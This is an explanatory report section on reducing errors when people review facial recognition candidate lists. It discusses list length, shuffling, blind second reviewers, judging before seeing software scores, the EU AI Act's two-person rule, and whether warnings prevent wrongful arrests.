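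Judging candidates one at a time doesn't guarantee fewer errors, because each extra candidate is another chance to be wrong. If a reviewer wrongly accepts 10 percent of lookalikes and judges eight of them independently, she has a 57 percent chance of accepting at least one.

Asking about every candidate makes some of these mistakes detectable. In about 19 percent of such lists, she would accept two or more people. At most one of them can be the person in the probe, so she or her supervisor would know that something had gone wrong. They would not get that warning if she stopped at the first face she accepted.

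In the four-city experiment, witnesses saw all the photos even after picking someone, and those who picked more than one person then chose between them. A reviewer who does the same is again judging the candidates relative to each other. It would be safer to treat accepting more than one candidate as a sign that the picture isn't good enough to tell them apart.

### Long lists make people guess

A lineup usually has six people, but a face search can return dozens or hundreds. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and Algorithms for Facial Recognition*, tested how list length affects people who compare one unfamiliar face with many. Lists of 100 images led to more false alarms and fewer correct matches, both among inexperienced reviewers in the first experiment and among experienced ones in the second. Reviewers were also slower and less confident with these lists.

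False alarms rose while correct matches fell, so a change in caution alone can't explain the result. The long lists made people worse at telling the right person from the wrong ones, and experience did not prevent this.

Heyer and colleagues also found that accurate answers tended to come quickly. When people searched the list and found no one, they seemed to start guessing, and those guesses were often wrong. Such guessing is worrying because a search should fail when the right person isn't in the gallery. People may be reluctant to finish without choosing anyone after looking through 100 faces.

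Showing the faces one at a time might reduce that pressure, since the reviewer would finish with 100 separate decisions instead of a single failed search. But the number of faces would still create a risk. If she had a 1 percent chance of wrongly accepting each face, and her decisions were independent, she would have about a 63 percent chance of accepting at least one wrong person. With a list of eight, the chance would be about 8 percent.

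Shortening the list is therefore probably a more dependable improvement than changing how it appears on the screen, but a shorter list may leave out the right person. This will seldom happen with good photos, since the software in the National Physical Laboratory's test nearly always put the right person first. With a poor frame from a shop camera, he may rank much lower, which tempts the police to ask for more candidates. But a poor frame also makes wrong candidates harder for the reviewer to reject, and a longer list contains more of them.

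### Shuffling the candidates

If candidates appear one at a time but in rank order, the reviewer will still know that the software ranked the first face as most similar. That alone may sway her, just as a candidate's position in the list swayed fingerprint examiners when researchers secretly shuffled their lists.

Two fingerprint specialists, Gibb and Riemen (2023), report that some examiners want "to remove the score and shuffle the candidate list for comparison". Stewart and Kukucka propose the same for faces. If the order is random and the reviewer knows it, she has no reason to pay more attention to the first face. She might still look harder at it because she is fresh, but over many searches this wouldn't favour any particular kind of candidate.

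Shuffling also removes useful information. If the right person is in the gallery, he is usually at or near the top of the ranked list, so a reviewer can find him quickly. Shuffling a list of eight delays her by a few minutes at most, but with a list of 100 she may have to work through dozens of poor candidates first and may be tired by the time she reaches him. Shuffling therefore makes most sense with a short list.

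The force can still use the software's ranking. The reviewer reports what she can see in the faces, and the investigator can consider the ranking separately. If she has already relied on the ranking, the investigator risks counting it twice, as with the confession in the earlier example.

### Adding people who cannot be the offender

Fillers let the police see when a witness has made a mistake. In the four-city experiment, about 42 percent of the people witnesses picked from simultaneous lineups were fillers, and nobody came under suspicion because of those picks.

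In a candidate list, every face belongs to a possible suspect. If the reviewer picks a wrong one, her answer looks the same as a correct match. Stewart and Kukucka quote a description of an all-suspect lineup as "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". They suggest adding faces of people who resemble the person in the probe but can't have committed the crime, for example because they had already died. The reviewer wouldn't know which faces these were.

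If she accepted a dead man, her supervisor would know that she couldn't reliably judge this probe. If she accepted someone else, her choice would be a little more convincing because she had avoided the known wrong answers. But with only four such faces mixed in with eight real candidates, this is a weak test. Someone picking at random would avoid the four known-innocent people two times out of three, but would avoid the fillers in an ordinary lineup only one time in six.

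The added faces would be more useful for measuring errors over many searches. Suppose that a force's reviewers accept 2 percent of the known-innocent faces they see. If they are just as likely to accept any other wrong candidate, then in searches where the offender isn't in the gallery:

8 candidates × 0.02 = 0.16 wrong acceptances per search

That is 16 for every 100 such searches. Police forces rarely have this kind of estimate. The method would also work on real probe images, including the blurred ones that laboratory tests often leave out.

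The accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the added faces resemble the probe about as closely as the wrong faces from the police gallery do. A database of people who have died is likely to be much smaller than a police gallery, so its closest lookalikes will tend to be less convincing. Reviewers would reject them more easily, and the force would underestimate how often reviewers accept living lookalikes. The force could reduce this problem by using only faces that the software scores about as high as the real candidates, but some probes might not have any. Adding four faces to a list of eight also makes it 50% longer, so a force that adopts this check should cut the number of real candidates to make room.

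## Does judging first, or adding a second reviewer, reduce errors?

When the software's scores are hidden and its candidates shuffled, the reviewer never sees the scores or the original order. Forensic scientists also use a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, which only delays information. An examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene and writes down what she sees before she looks at anything that comes from a suspect. In 2021 Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version for expert decisions of any kind, including those that involve no comparison, such as an investigator's first impression of a crime scene. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* explains that, under the expanded version, people should avoid irrelevant information altogether and should minimise, delay and document relevant information that could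 bias them.

Dror and Kukucka suggest ordering the information an expert sees by how strongly each item could bias the expert, how objective it is and how relevant it is to the decision. A reviewer comparing faces can see the date of a mugshot early, because it is relevant but is little indication of whether the faces match. The similarity score is more likely to sway her, so she should see it late or not at all.

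### One candidate, step by step

In the stolen jacket example, the software's top candidate is an innocent man with a scar on his chin that the thief doesn't have. Suppose that the reviewer has to save each entry before the next item appears on her screen:

| Step | What the reviewer enters or sees |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the probe image | Chin well lit, no marks. Straight hairline. Left ear hidden. |
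| 2. Compare it with the candidate | Similar nose and hairline. The candidate has a scar on his chin. |
| 3. Record a judgement and confidence | "Different", fairly sure. |
| 4. See the score | 93 percent, first of eight. |
| 5. Log any change | "Same", fairly sure. Shadow may hide the scar. |

The only thing she learned between her two judgements was the score. Her reason for changing her mind also conflicts with her first entry, which described the chin as well lit. If she had recorded only her final answer, her supervisor would have seen "same" and a plausible remark about shadow.

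The procedure revealed the score's influence but did not prevent it. Similarly, in the Madrid fingerprint case, the features the first examiner marked before the search later helped investigators explain his mistake, but marking them hadn't stopped him from making it.

The investigator should receive the judgement from step 3 and the score as separate items, so that the score doesn't count twice.

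A log is less informative when the reviewer is wrong from the start. If she accepts the lookalike in step 3, a high score in step 4 gives her no reason to change her decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out more generally that nobody can infer reliance on an AI system when the person's first decision already agreed with it. Her recorded confidence might still rise, which would show that the score had some effect.

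Frequent disagreement with the software also doesn't prove that an agency's reviewers are catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on several kinds of data, people overrode the advice in 30.5 percent of decisions. About two thirds of the advice they overrode was right.

After many cases, the software may influence even a reviewer's first judgement. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, people rated each pair of faces before seeing the system's answer for it, but they had already seen its answers to earlier pairs. Some people saw only the system's verdicts, nine tenths of which were "match". Their criterion for calling a pair a match in these first ratings dropped early in the session and then levelled off. It fell more gradually among people who saw scores. Some of the drop may have come from the faces themselves, since most of the pairs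 did match.

### When people judge before they see the answer

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether delaying the software's answer makes people better at using it. Participants, recruited online in Germany, saw pairs of frontal photos of men. The answers came from FaceNet, an openly available network that judged 92.5 percent of the pairs correctly. Participants knew it could be wrong but not how often.

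In one experiment, 80 people saw the software's answer from the start for half of the pairs and had to ask for it for the other half, which they did 27 percent of the time. Their overall accuracy was about the same either way. When they asked for the answer, they tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. On pairs that the software got wrong, they did best when they hadn't asked, but this comparison overstates the benefit of not asking, because people are more likely to skip the answer on pairs they find easy.

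Another 77 people always saw the verdict and could also ask for a similarity score. They asked for it on 12 percent of the correct verdicts and 20 percent of the wrong ones, so they had some sense of when to be suspicious. About 12 percent of the verdicts they queried were wrong, compared with 7.5 percent of all verdicts. The score did not help them act on their suspicions, and making it optional did not improve their overall accuracy.

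The last experiment comes closest to sequential unmasking. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs without any answer and 40 with the answer on the screen from the start. For another 40, they judged first and saw the software's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, after which they could change their minds. Most of the figures below come from combining the published percentages:

| | Overall accuracy | Software's errors caught | Software's correct answers rejected |
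|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 92.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Answer on screen from the start | 92.3% | 72% | 6% |
| Judging first: initial judgement | 88.3% | 74% | 11% |
| Judging first: final judgement | 93.2% | 62% | 4% |

The two ways of showing the answer did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. But people who judged first caught significantly fewer of the software's errors, even though judging first is meant to help people catch more of them.

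Kokje and colleagues attribute this to shared errors. If a person made the same mistake as the software, the screen showed no disagreement, so the person had no reason to look again. That can't be the whole explanation, because showing the software's answer from the start doesn't warn such a person either. How people responded to disagreements also seems to have contributed. Their first judgements caught 74 percent of the software's errors, but they then gave up about one in six of these correct objections.

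Judging first does look better when the shared errors are excluded, as Kokje and colleagues point out. But researchers can identify those errors only when people have recorded a first judgement, so excluding them removes difficult pairs from the judge-first group alone. The result is also less certain than one would expect from the number of participants, because the software was wrong on only nine of the 120 pairs.

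Letting people change their answers still improved overall accuracy. In 1,000 such pairs, they would disagree with the software about 154 times and change their answer 67 times, correcting 58 mistakes and making nine new ones. They were no more confident after correcting a mistake than after making one, so a supervisor couldn't use their confidence to tell good changes from bad ones.

An agency that mainly wants to avoid wrong matches could treat a disagreement between the reviewer and the software as a warning and send the pair to someone else, instead of asking the same reviewer to reconsider. In this experiment, the software was wrong in about 36 percent of disagreements, compared with 7.5 percent of all pairs.

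Accuracy also rose in the experiments by Hua and colleagues and by Mueller and colleagues, where everybody judged first. These experiments had no comparison group that saw the answer from the start, so we can't tell whether the order made a difference.

What the reviewer sees after judging may also matter. In a separate paper, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) always showed the software's verdict immediately, sometimes with a similarity score. The score raised accuracy by about one percentage point, but only because people followed correct verdicts more often. It did not help them catch wrong ones, and it made them more certain of their answers. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, where the score appeared without a verdict, people relied on it less when it was close to the threshold. Revealing the score alone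 may therefore be better, though the two experiments also used different faces and software.

### Results from other kinds of decision

Results from experiments outside face matching are mixed. In an experiment on nutrition, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when the design made them engage with the problem first. In one of these designs, people had to ask for the advice, but the published results combine it with the others, so it is hard to tell whether it helped. In Papenkordt (2024), people classified objects and could ask for an explanation of the AI's answer. Those who asked rejected fewer correct answers but accepted just as many wrong ones.

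*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, perhaps because they had already committed to their own findings. They did not take longer than those who saw the AI's findings from the start.

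Kokje and colleagues measured accuracy and agreement but not time, so we don't know how much longer face reviewers take when they judge first. The added time is probably small for a reviewer who was going to compare the faces carefully anyway, since she only has to save her answer before the score appears. A reviewer who used to approve high scores at a glance would need much longer, but she would spend the extra time on the comparison she was supposed to be making.

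### A second reviewer who does not know the answer

Stewart and Kukucka recommend blind verification, in which the second reviewer doesn't know the first one's answer, for every judgement in a face search. The more often the two reviewers make the same mistakes, the less this helps.

Suppose that each reviewer wrongly accepts 20 percent of lookalikes, about the rate for the most convincing wrong matches in Edakoth and colleagues' test, and that the police act only if both say "same". If their errors are unrelated, both will accept a wrong match 4 percent of the time:

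0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

In practice, some lookalikes fool almost everyone. Suppose that each reviewer accepts only 5 percent of the easier lookalikes, which make up four fifths of the total, but 80 percent of the rest. Each still accepts 20 percent on average, but now both accept a wrong match 13 percent of the time:

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.80² = 0.13

If the second reviewer also knows that the first said "same", she may go along with it. The table assumes that she does so without a real comparison either half of the time or always:

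| Second reviewer | Wrong matches that both accept |
|---|---|
| Blind, with unrelated errors | 4% |
| Blind, but the same lookalikes tend to fool both | 13% |
| Knows the first answer and goes along with it half of the time | 16.5% |
| Knows the first answer and always goes along with it | 20% |

In the last row, the second reviewer adds nothing, although the file contains two signatures. People do go along with answers they could have seen were wrong. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, a manuscript reporting the five experiments described earlier, Carragher and Hancock (2022) made their simulated software fail only on pairs that more than 89 percent of people get right without help. Participants still often failed to correct its errors.

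Requiring two people to agree also means missing some true matches. If each reviewer accepts 80 percent of true matches and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only 64 percent. Treated as a single judge, the pair is better at telling faces apart than one reviewer (a d′ of 2.1 rather than 1.7) and more cautious (a c of 0.7 rather than 0). If the reviewers share their mistakes to the extent assumed in the second row of the table, for true matches as well as false ones, the pair's d′ is barely higher than one reviewer's. The second person then adds mostly caution, which the agency could get for less money by asking one person to demand more evidence.

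People seem to share many of their mistakes. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, different groups' average ratings of the pairs correlated at about 0.9 with each other, but only at about 0.3 to 0.5 with the software's scores. Averages hide differences between individuals, so two particular reviewers will agree less closely than the groups did. But the comparison suggests that a second person is more likely than the software to repeat the first person's mistake.

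The software's errors are also related to people's errors. In Kokje and colleagues' last experiment, people's first judgements were wrong on 26 percent of the pairs that the software got wrong and 11 percent of those it got right. Both were wrong on about 1.9 percent of pairs, roughly twice the 0.9 percent expected if their errors were unrelated.

An agency can reduce shared errors by pairing people who tend to make different mistakes, such as a super-recogniser and a forensic examiner. It also has to keep verification blind. If the second reviewer receives only pairs that the first reviewer accepted, she knows the first reviewer's decision without being told. The agency could prevent this by mixing in pairs that the first reviewer rejected. British operators pass a face on to the investigating officer only if they think it matches, so the officer's comparison is not blind.

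Blind verification takes more time than delaying a score, because somebody has to do the whole comparison again. Examiners in the European proficiency test spent an average of about 26 minutes on each pair. Checking every candidate twice would be a heavy burden for a police force, but repeating the check only for the few candidates it might arrest would add little work.

### Averaging a person's rating with the machine's

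An agency can collect the reviewer's and the software's judgements separately and combine them with a formula, instead of letting the reviewer decide what to do with the software's answer. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) tested this with existing data from 73 people, including 27 forensic face examiners and 32 students, who had each judged 84 pairs of faces. They had 30 seconds per pair and used a scale from 1 (sure it is the same person) to 5 (sure it is different people).

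The software's output is a distance between two templates, which is larger for faces that look less alike. Phillips and colleagues stretched these distances to fit the range of the human ratings:

rescaled distance = (distance − lowest) / (highest − lowest) × (5 − 1) + 1

They then averaged the software's rating and the reviewer's. If the distances run from 10 to 50 and a pair has a distance of 20, the software's rating is 2. If the reviewer gives the same pair a 4, the combined rating is 3. The reviewer never sees the software's rating, so it can't influence hers.

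The software alone scored 0.947 on the same accuracy measure used in the European proficiency test. Averaging its judgments with each person's gave a mean score of 0.962, but about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the software alone, and the worst scored 0.874. The benefit shrank as the gap in ability between the person and the software grew.

The bell-curve model helps explain why. If two judges' errors are unrelated and both ratings count equally, the average has

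d′ = (d′₁ + d′₂) / √2

The combined d′ is higher than the better judge's own d′ only if the weaker judge's d′ is at least about 41 percent of the better judge's. Below that threshold, the weaker judge's rating adds more noise than information. The threshold is higher when the judges share errors, because the second rating then adds less new information.

Phillips and colleagues therefore looked for the point at which the human rating should be left out. The best cut-off was a gap of 0.092 between the person and the software, so the software decided alone when the person scored below 0.855. With this rule, mean accuracy rose to 0.969 and no combination did worse than the software. People above the cut-off could improve the result even if they were clearly less accurate than the software.

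On a second test, with 184 people and the 20 difficult pairs from the 2018 study of examiners and super-recognisers, the software scored 0.958. Averaging it with everyone lowered the mean score to 0.944, while leaving out the weakest people raised it to 0.975. But the best cut-off was a gap of 0.188, twice as large as before. In terms of d′, the first cut-off corresponds to a reviewer with roughly 65 percent of the software's ability, and the second to one with roughly 43 percent.

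An agency can't simply adopt either number. Phillips and colleagues chose each cut-off using the same data they tested it on, which makes the benefit of selecting people look larger than it would be with new faces. The algorithms date from 2015 and 2017. Two commercial systems have since scored 100 percent on the 20 pairs in the second test, so adding a human rating can't improve their scores on it. A human rating might still help with harder pictures, but the agency would have to measure its own staff and software on pictures like those in its cases.

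The agency could also give the weaker judge less weight instead of leaving her out. Under the same model, a weighted average never does worse than the better judge alone if the agency knows how good each judge is. The agency could also pair people with each other. On the first test, the best possible pairs did about as well as people selectively combined with the software, but random pairs did far worse.

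These tests used pairs of faces that researchers had put together, but a candidate list contains faces that the software scored highly. Even a wrong candidate will nearly always have a high score, so averaging that score with the reviewer's rating pulls the result towards "same" when her doubts are most useful. The averaging formula would have to come from tests on real candidate lists, including lists without the right person.

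In *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases*, Knoche and Rigoll (2023) used a person's judgement instead of the software's only when the software was uncertain and the person was more certain. Sixty people judged difficult pairs of faces without seeing the software's answers. Using their judgements this way improved accuracy by 0 to 2.35 percentage points across three networks and four sets of 6,000 pairs.

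The largest gain came where accuracy was lowest, with a network that had scored 73.5 percent on masked faces. People decided 1,871 of the pairs, for a net gain of about 141 correct answers. The best network on masked faces gained only about three correct answers from 325 human decisions. This approach saves a lot of work, but people never see a lookalike that the software accepts with great certainty.

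### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a second reviewer for remote biometric identification, which includes searching a gallery for an unknown face and recognising people who walk past a camera. It doesn't apply to a gate that only checks whether a traveller matches a passport. An organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

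Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt from the requirement for a second reviewer only where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exemption could remove the second reviewer from police searches, where a wrong match can lead to an arrest.

The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date for remote biometric identification is 2 December 2027.

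It is less clear whether the two people have to work independently. The word "separately" suggests that each must make their own check, so a manager who signs off a colleague's conclusion without looking at the faces probably wouldn't count. But the article doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first person's answer or the software's score. Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, and adds that automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough.

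An operator could therefore accept a match and send it as a match to a colleague, who could look at the faces and confirm it. That may well satisfy the wording, although a court could read "separately" more strictly. British police already have two people compare faces in this way, but it didn't protect Alvi Choudhury. The article also sets no minimum accuracy for either person, so two people with the necessary training could meet the requirement even if they are poor at matching faces.

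An organisation that wants two real judgements can do more than the article clearly requires. Its software can hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has saved hers, and record the time of each entry. No one can tell from a log of two approvals alone whether the second reviewer compared the faces or just clicked "confirm".

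## Do warnings and cautionary instructions work?

Agencies probably use so many warnings partly because they take almost no time or money, whereas a second review takes staff time and hiding a score means changing the software. In the stolen jacket example, an officer might tell the shop assistant that the thief may not be among the photos. A trainer might tell the reviewer that the software makes mistakes, and the investigator might see a notice on the search report that a match is only a lead.

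Each warning targets a different mistake. The shop assistant might pick the man who looks most like the culprit because she assumes that one of the men must be guilty. The reviewer might give the software's answer too much weight. The investigator might arrest someone based on a match that nobody has corroborated, even if the reviewer compared the faces carefully. Researchers have tested the shop assistant's warning in dozens of experiments, but there is much less evidence about the other two.

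### "The person may or may not be in this lineup"

In an early test, Malpass and Devine (1981) hired a man to commit a crime during a lecture, according to Florida Tech's *Eyewitness Errors*. Over the next three evenings, 100 witnesses viewed live lineups, some with the culprit and some without him. Some witnesses heard biased instructions, which implied that they should choose someone, while others had an explicit option to choose nobody. Witnesses who heard the biased instructions often chose someone. Witnesses chose least often when they had the option to choose nobody and the culprit was absent, so any choice was a mistake.

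Steblay, in *Reforming Eyewitness Identification*, explains why it matters to add a short warning that the culprit may not be in the lineup. Without it, a witness may assume that the police wouldn't hold a lineup unless they had caught someone, which encourages her to pick the closest likeness. Steblay's 1997 review combined 22 tests with a total of 2,588 witnesses. The warning greatly reduced mistaken picks and did not seem to reduce correct ones.

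That second result is odd. If the caution makes witnesses demand a better likeness before they choose, some who only half recognise the culprit should stop choosing him. *A Re-examination of the Effects of Biased Lineup Instructions in Eyewitness Identification*, Clark's 2005 reanalysis of the same studies, found clear evidence that biased instructions do raise correct picks. A later review by Steblay, with 16 experiments and about 3,200 witnesses, points the same way. Its results appear in the National Academies' *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*:

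| Witness's choice | 1997 review, biased instruction | 1997 review, caution | Later review, no caution | Later review, caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit present: picked him | 53% | 54% | 59% | 54% |
| Culprit present: picked a filler | – | – | 26% | 15% |
| Culprit absent: picked anyone | 65% | 40% | 70% | 43% |
| Culprit absent: picked the innocent suspect | – | – | 40% | 19% |

In the later review, leaving out the caution produced about 16 more picks per 100 lineups that contained the culprit, 5 of him and 11 of fillers. Blind guessing in a lineup of six would have produced fewer than three correct picks out of those 16. So some of the witnesses who pick no one when cautioned do remember something, as Clark argued. But most of the picks they make without the caution are wrong, which explains why the loss of correct picks is small and why an early review could miss it.

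The loss is probably worth accepting. Clark, in *Blackstone and the Balance of Eyewitness Identification Evidence*, discusses the old legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Suppose that police hold 1,000 lineups and half of the suspects are innocent:

Innocent suspects spared: 500 × (0.40 − 0.19) = 105

Guilty suspects missed: 500 × (0.59 − 0.54) = 25

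If only a tenth of the suspects were innocent, the caution would spare 21 innocent people and miss 45 guilty ones. That is about two guilty people missed for each innocent person spared, far below the ten-to-one limit. The caution would fail that standard only if fewer than about 2 percent of suspects were innocent.

These figures may exaggerate the benefit in ordinary cases. If witnesses were equally likely to mistakenly pick any of the six people in a lineup, those who heard no caution would have picked the innocent suspect about 12 percent of the time. They picked him 40 percent of the time, probably because researchers often choose an innocent suspect who resembles the culprit. That resemblance makes the experiments less like an ordinary inquiry and more like one that starts from a face search.

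For such a lookalike, the caution helps, but the risk of a mistaken identification remains high. A witness's pick multiplies the odds that the suspect is guilty by about 1.5 without the caution (59/40) and by about 2.8 with it (54/19). If the suspect had a 10 percent chance of being guilty beforehand, a cautioned witness's pick raises it to only about 24 percent.

It is also uncertain how well results from staged crimes carry over to real ones. Kohnken and Maass (1988), in *Eyewitness Testimony*, had 76 students watch a theft and then view a lineup without the thief. They told half the students beforehand that the theft was part of an experiment. The two groups differed significantly in how often they tried to identify someone, but other early studies comparing real and pretend crimes found no such difference.

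An officer can also undo the caution. In one experiment, some witnesses were told that they could surely pick the perpetrator before they were told that he might not be there. They made more false identifications and were more certain of their answers than witnesses who heard only the caution. An officer who knows who the suspect is can also influence a witness in less obvious ways. Greathouse and Bull Kovera (2009), in *Instruction Bias and Lineup Presentation Moderate the Effects of Administrator Knowledge*, tested 234 pairs of witnesses and lineup administrators. The administrator's knowledge most affected picks of the suspect when the witness saw all the photos at once and heard biased instructions. The caution therefore seems to work best alongside other precautions, such as using an officer who doesn't know who the suspect is.

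All of this evidence comes from witnesses working from memory. An agency could give its face reviewers an equivalent instruction, that the person in the probe may not be in the gallery. This seems likely to help, because reviewers too may assume that one of the candidates must be right. The agency could test this by giving the instruction to half of its reviewers and having both halves check lists with and without the right person.

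### Telling a reviewer that the software makes mistakes

A general warning about errors is weak because it applies equally to every match. It can make a reviewer more suspicious of all the candidates, but it doesn't help her identify which one is wrong. Like the supervisor's lecture about wrongful arrests, it can raise c, but it is unclear how it could raise d′.

Experiments on face matching fit this fairly well, though the evidence is indirect. Fysh and Bindemann told some students to ignore the labels and others to check each pair. Wrong labels swayed both groups, but they swayed the students told to ignore them less. The instruction may therefore have helped, though the comparison is loose because the two groups took part in separate experiments.

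Telling people how accurate the software is doesn't reliably teach them when to overrule it either. Hua and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues both did this, and people still overruled correct answers. Neither experiment had a group that used the software without being told its accuracy, so we can't tell whether the information helped.

An accuracy figure from a test can also fail to tell a reviewer what she needs to know. It would be more useful to tell her roughly how often the right person is missing from the gallery in her own police force's searches.

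A single figure can also hide large differences between groups. The ACLU's *Request for Comment on Law Enforcement Agencies’ Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) cites an NEC algorithm that found the right person in more than 98 percent of searches in some NIST tests. In other NIST tests, the algorithm produced false matches for Black men more than three times as often as for white men.

People who already distrust the software may not need a warning. Privacy SOS, a site with articles by staff of the ACLU of Massachusetts, argues that even a reviewer who understands that algorithms are biased could still be influenced by them. It bases this on Howard and colleagues' finding that it made little difference whether a label came from a person or a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted people than said they distrusted computers. But most volunteers distrusted neither,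 so the averages can't show that distrust offers no protection.

Participants who distrusted the system in Carragher and colleagues' 2024 experiment caught more of its errors, which is some evidence that distrust helps. But they already distrusted the system when the experiment began, and a warning might not make someone who trusts it equally distrustful.

A warning about a particular match could help more than a general one, because it can show the reviewer where to be careful. The Federation of American Scientists recommends developing tools that signal when a result is unreliable, for example because the probe image is poor. But someone still has to act on the signal, and the Michigan State Police did not do so with the poor image in Robert Williams's case.

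### "Investigative lead only"

Nearly everyone involved in American police face recognition warns investigators not to treat a match as proof. The ACLU collected such warnings from police associations, state agencies, the Department of Homeland Security and the companies that sell the software. The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a match "a strong clue, and nothing more". Rank One Computing, a vendor, says face recognition should not be the only basis for probable cause. Clearview AI makes police agencies acknowledge in their contracts that its results are "indicative and not definitive".

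Nijeer Parks's case shows most clearly how such a warning can fail. The New Jersey detective who requested the search filled in a form that carried the notice "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD, NOT PROBABLE CAUSE TO MAKE AN ARREST". He then obtained an arrest warrant by stating that the software had produced "a high profile comparison" and that the suspect "was identified as Nijeer Parks", and Parks spent ten days in jail.

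In other cases, the warning may never have reached the person who needed it. A Louisiana agency had signed Clearview's contract, but the detective who sought a warrant for Randal Quran Reid may not have read it. He told the judge only that "a credible source" had identified Reid. The judge signed the warrant without knowing that the source was a face search, and so had no reason to ask for corroboration.

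Many police officers did take another step after the search, but it was a poor one. The details in this table come mostly from the ACLU's comment and from Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*:

| Person arrested | What police had besides the search | What would probably have cleared them |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | An officer who had seen the suspect thought the face matched | DNA and fingerprint results |
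| Randal Quran Reid | Nothing | His whereabouts: he had never been to Louisiana |
| Robert Williams | A lineup pick by someone who had only watched the footage | His whereabouts: he was driving home, miles outside Detroit |
| Michael Oliver | An eyewitness's lineup pick | His visible tattoos, which the suspect lacked |
| Porcha Woodruff | An eyewitness's lineup pick | Her advanced pregnancy |

In a sixth case, Maryland police showed Alonzo Sawyer's former parole officer a picture of a man who had assaulted a bus driver, and the parole officer thought it looked like Sawyer. The parole officer later took this back, but Sawyer had spent nine days in jail.

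In every case except Reid's, someone besides the person who ran the search had looked at a face and agreed with the match. An officer could honestly believe that this was the "further investigation" the notices call for, because the notices rarely explain what counts. Clearer wording might help with this misunderstanding, but it would do little for officers who know the rule and ignore it, or who never learned it, like many of the British database users in the Home Office survey.

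### What "five of seven" can prove

One statistic seems to show that these notices don't work. Police had received explicit warnings in at least five of seven wrongful arrests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*, which credits an April 2024 ACLU submission to the US Commission on Civil Rights.

The number can't come from the ACLU's comment to the Justice and Homeland Security departments that January, in which the ACLU counted only six known cases. Wessler, of the ACLU, mentions at least seven cases in his 30 April post but doesn't say how many involved a warning.

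The two documents suggest how the ACLU could have reached five. Together they name seven people: the six above and Harvey Eugene Murphy Jr., whom Houston police arrested. Two of the five could be Parks's case, where the detective had the form, and Reid's, where the agency had the contract. The three Detroit cases would bring the total to five if the city's policy or the notice on Michigan State Police reports covered all of them. This is a reconstruction, and the ACLU may have counted differently.

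If the count is right, warnings don't always prevent wrongful arrests. The count can't show how many they have prevented, because the series doesn't include cases where an officer reads the warning, checks an alibi and drops the lead.

Clark explains the general problem with a made-up factor that is present in 20 of 100 known false convictions. It looks like a cause until someone finds that it is also present in 20 percent of correct identifications. Warnings are so common that they would turn up in most wrongful arrests whether they worked or not. Suppose that 95 percent of face searches come with one:

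- If warnings had no effect, between six and seven of seven wrongful arrests should involve a warning. "At least five" is compatible with that.
- If exactly five did, wrongful arrests would be about eight times as common, relative to the number of searches, where police had no warning. Warnings would then look very effective.

Seven cases are far too few to choose between these conclusions. To measure the effect, a police force could print the notice on a random half of its reports and record what investigators did next. The force might reasonably refuse to withhold the warning from any investigator, but it could still compare the usual notice with a more specific one.

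Wessler concludes from the cases that police access to the technology "must be strictly curtailed", preferably by bans. He also concedes that nobody knows why the warnings failed, and lists trust in computers, poor training, pressure to close cases, racism and a lack of consequences as possible reasons. The reason matters because training would help officers who don't know the rule but probably wouldn't relieve pressure to close cases.

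### What a judge tells the jury

Judges can warn juries about identification evidence. New Jersey adopted some of the best-known instructions after the state supreme court's decision in *State v. Henderson* (2011). They explain how conditions such as bad light, stress or a suggestive lineup can make an identification less reliable.

The instructions are meant to make jurors more discerning, so that they rely on good identifications and doubt bad ones. They could instead make jurors more sceptical of every witness. Suppose jurors convict 60 percent of the time when the identification is strong and 40 percent when it is weak. If the instructions change those rates to 60 and 25 percent, jurors have become more discerning. If the rates change to 45 and 27 percent, jurors have mostly become harder to convince. This is again the difference between d′ and c, and Clark applies the same theory to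 jurors. He cautions that the theory leaves out a lot, since jurors also judge whether the evidence fits together as a story.

Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) tested the detailed Henderson instructions on mock jurors who watched a trial with either strong or weak identification evidence. The instructions made jurors less willing to convict in both versions but no better at telling strong evidence from weak. This was one experiment with one trial, so the instructions might still improve jurors' judgment in other cases.

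Some extra scepticism may be justified when the suspect came from a face search. A New Jersey appeal court pointed out in 2023 that a lineup built around a wrong match leaves the witness with "no actual perpetrator to choose", as the ACLU notes. But jurors can take this into account only if somebody tells them about the search. Most cases also end in a plea bargain before reaching a jury, and people like Parks and Sawyer were harmed long before a trial could have started.

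### Warnings and locked steps

An officer can make an arrest without acting on a warning. A rule can instead require someone to do a particular check and record the result before the arrest.

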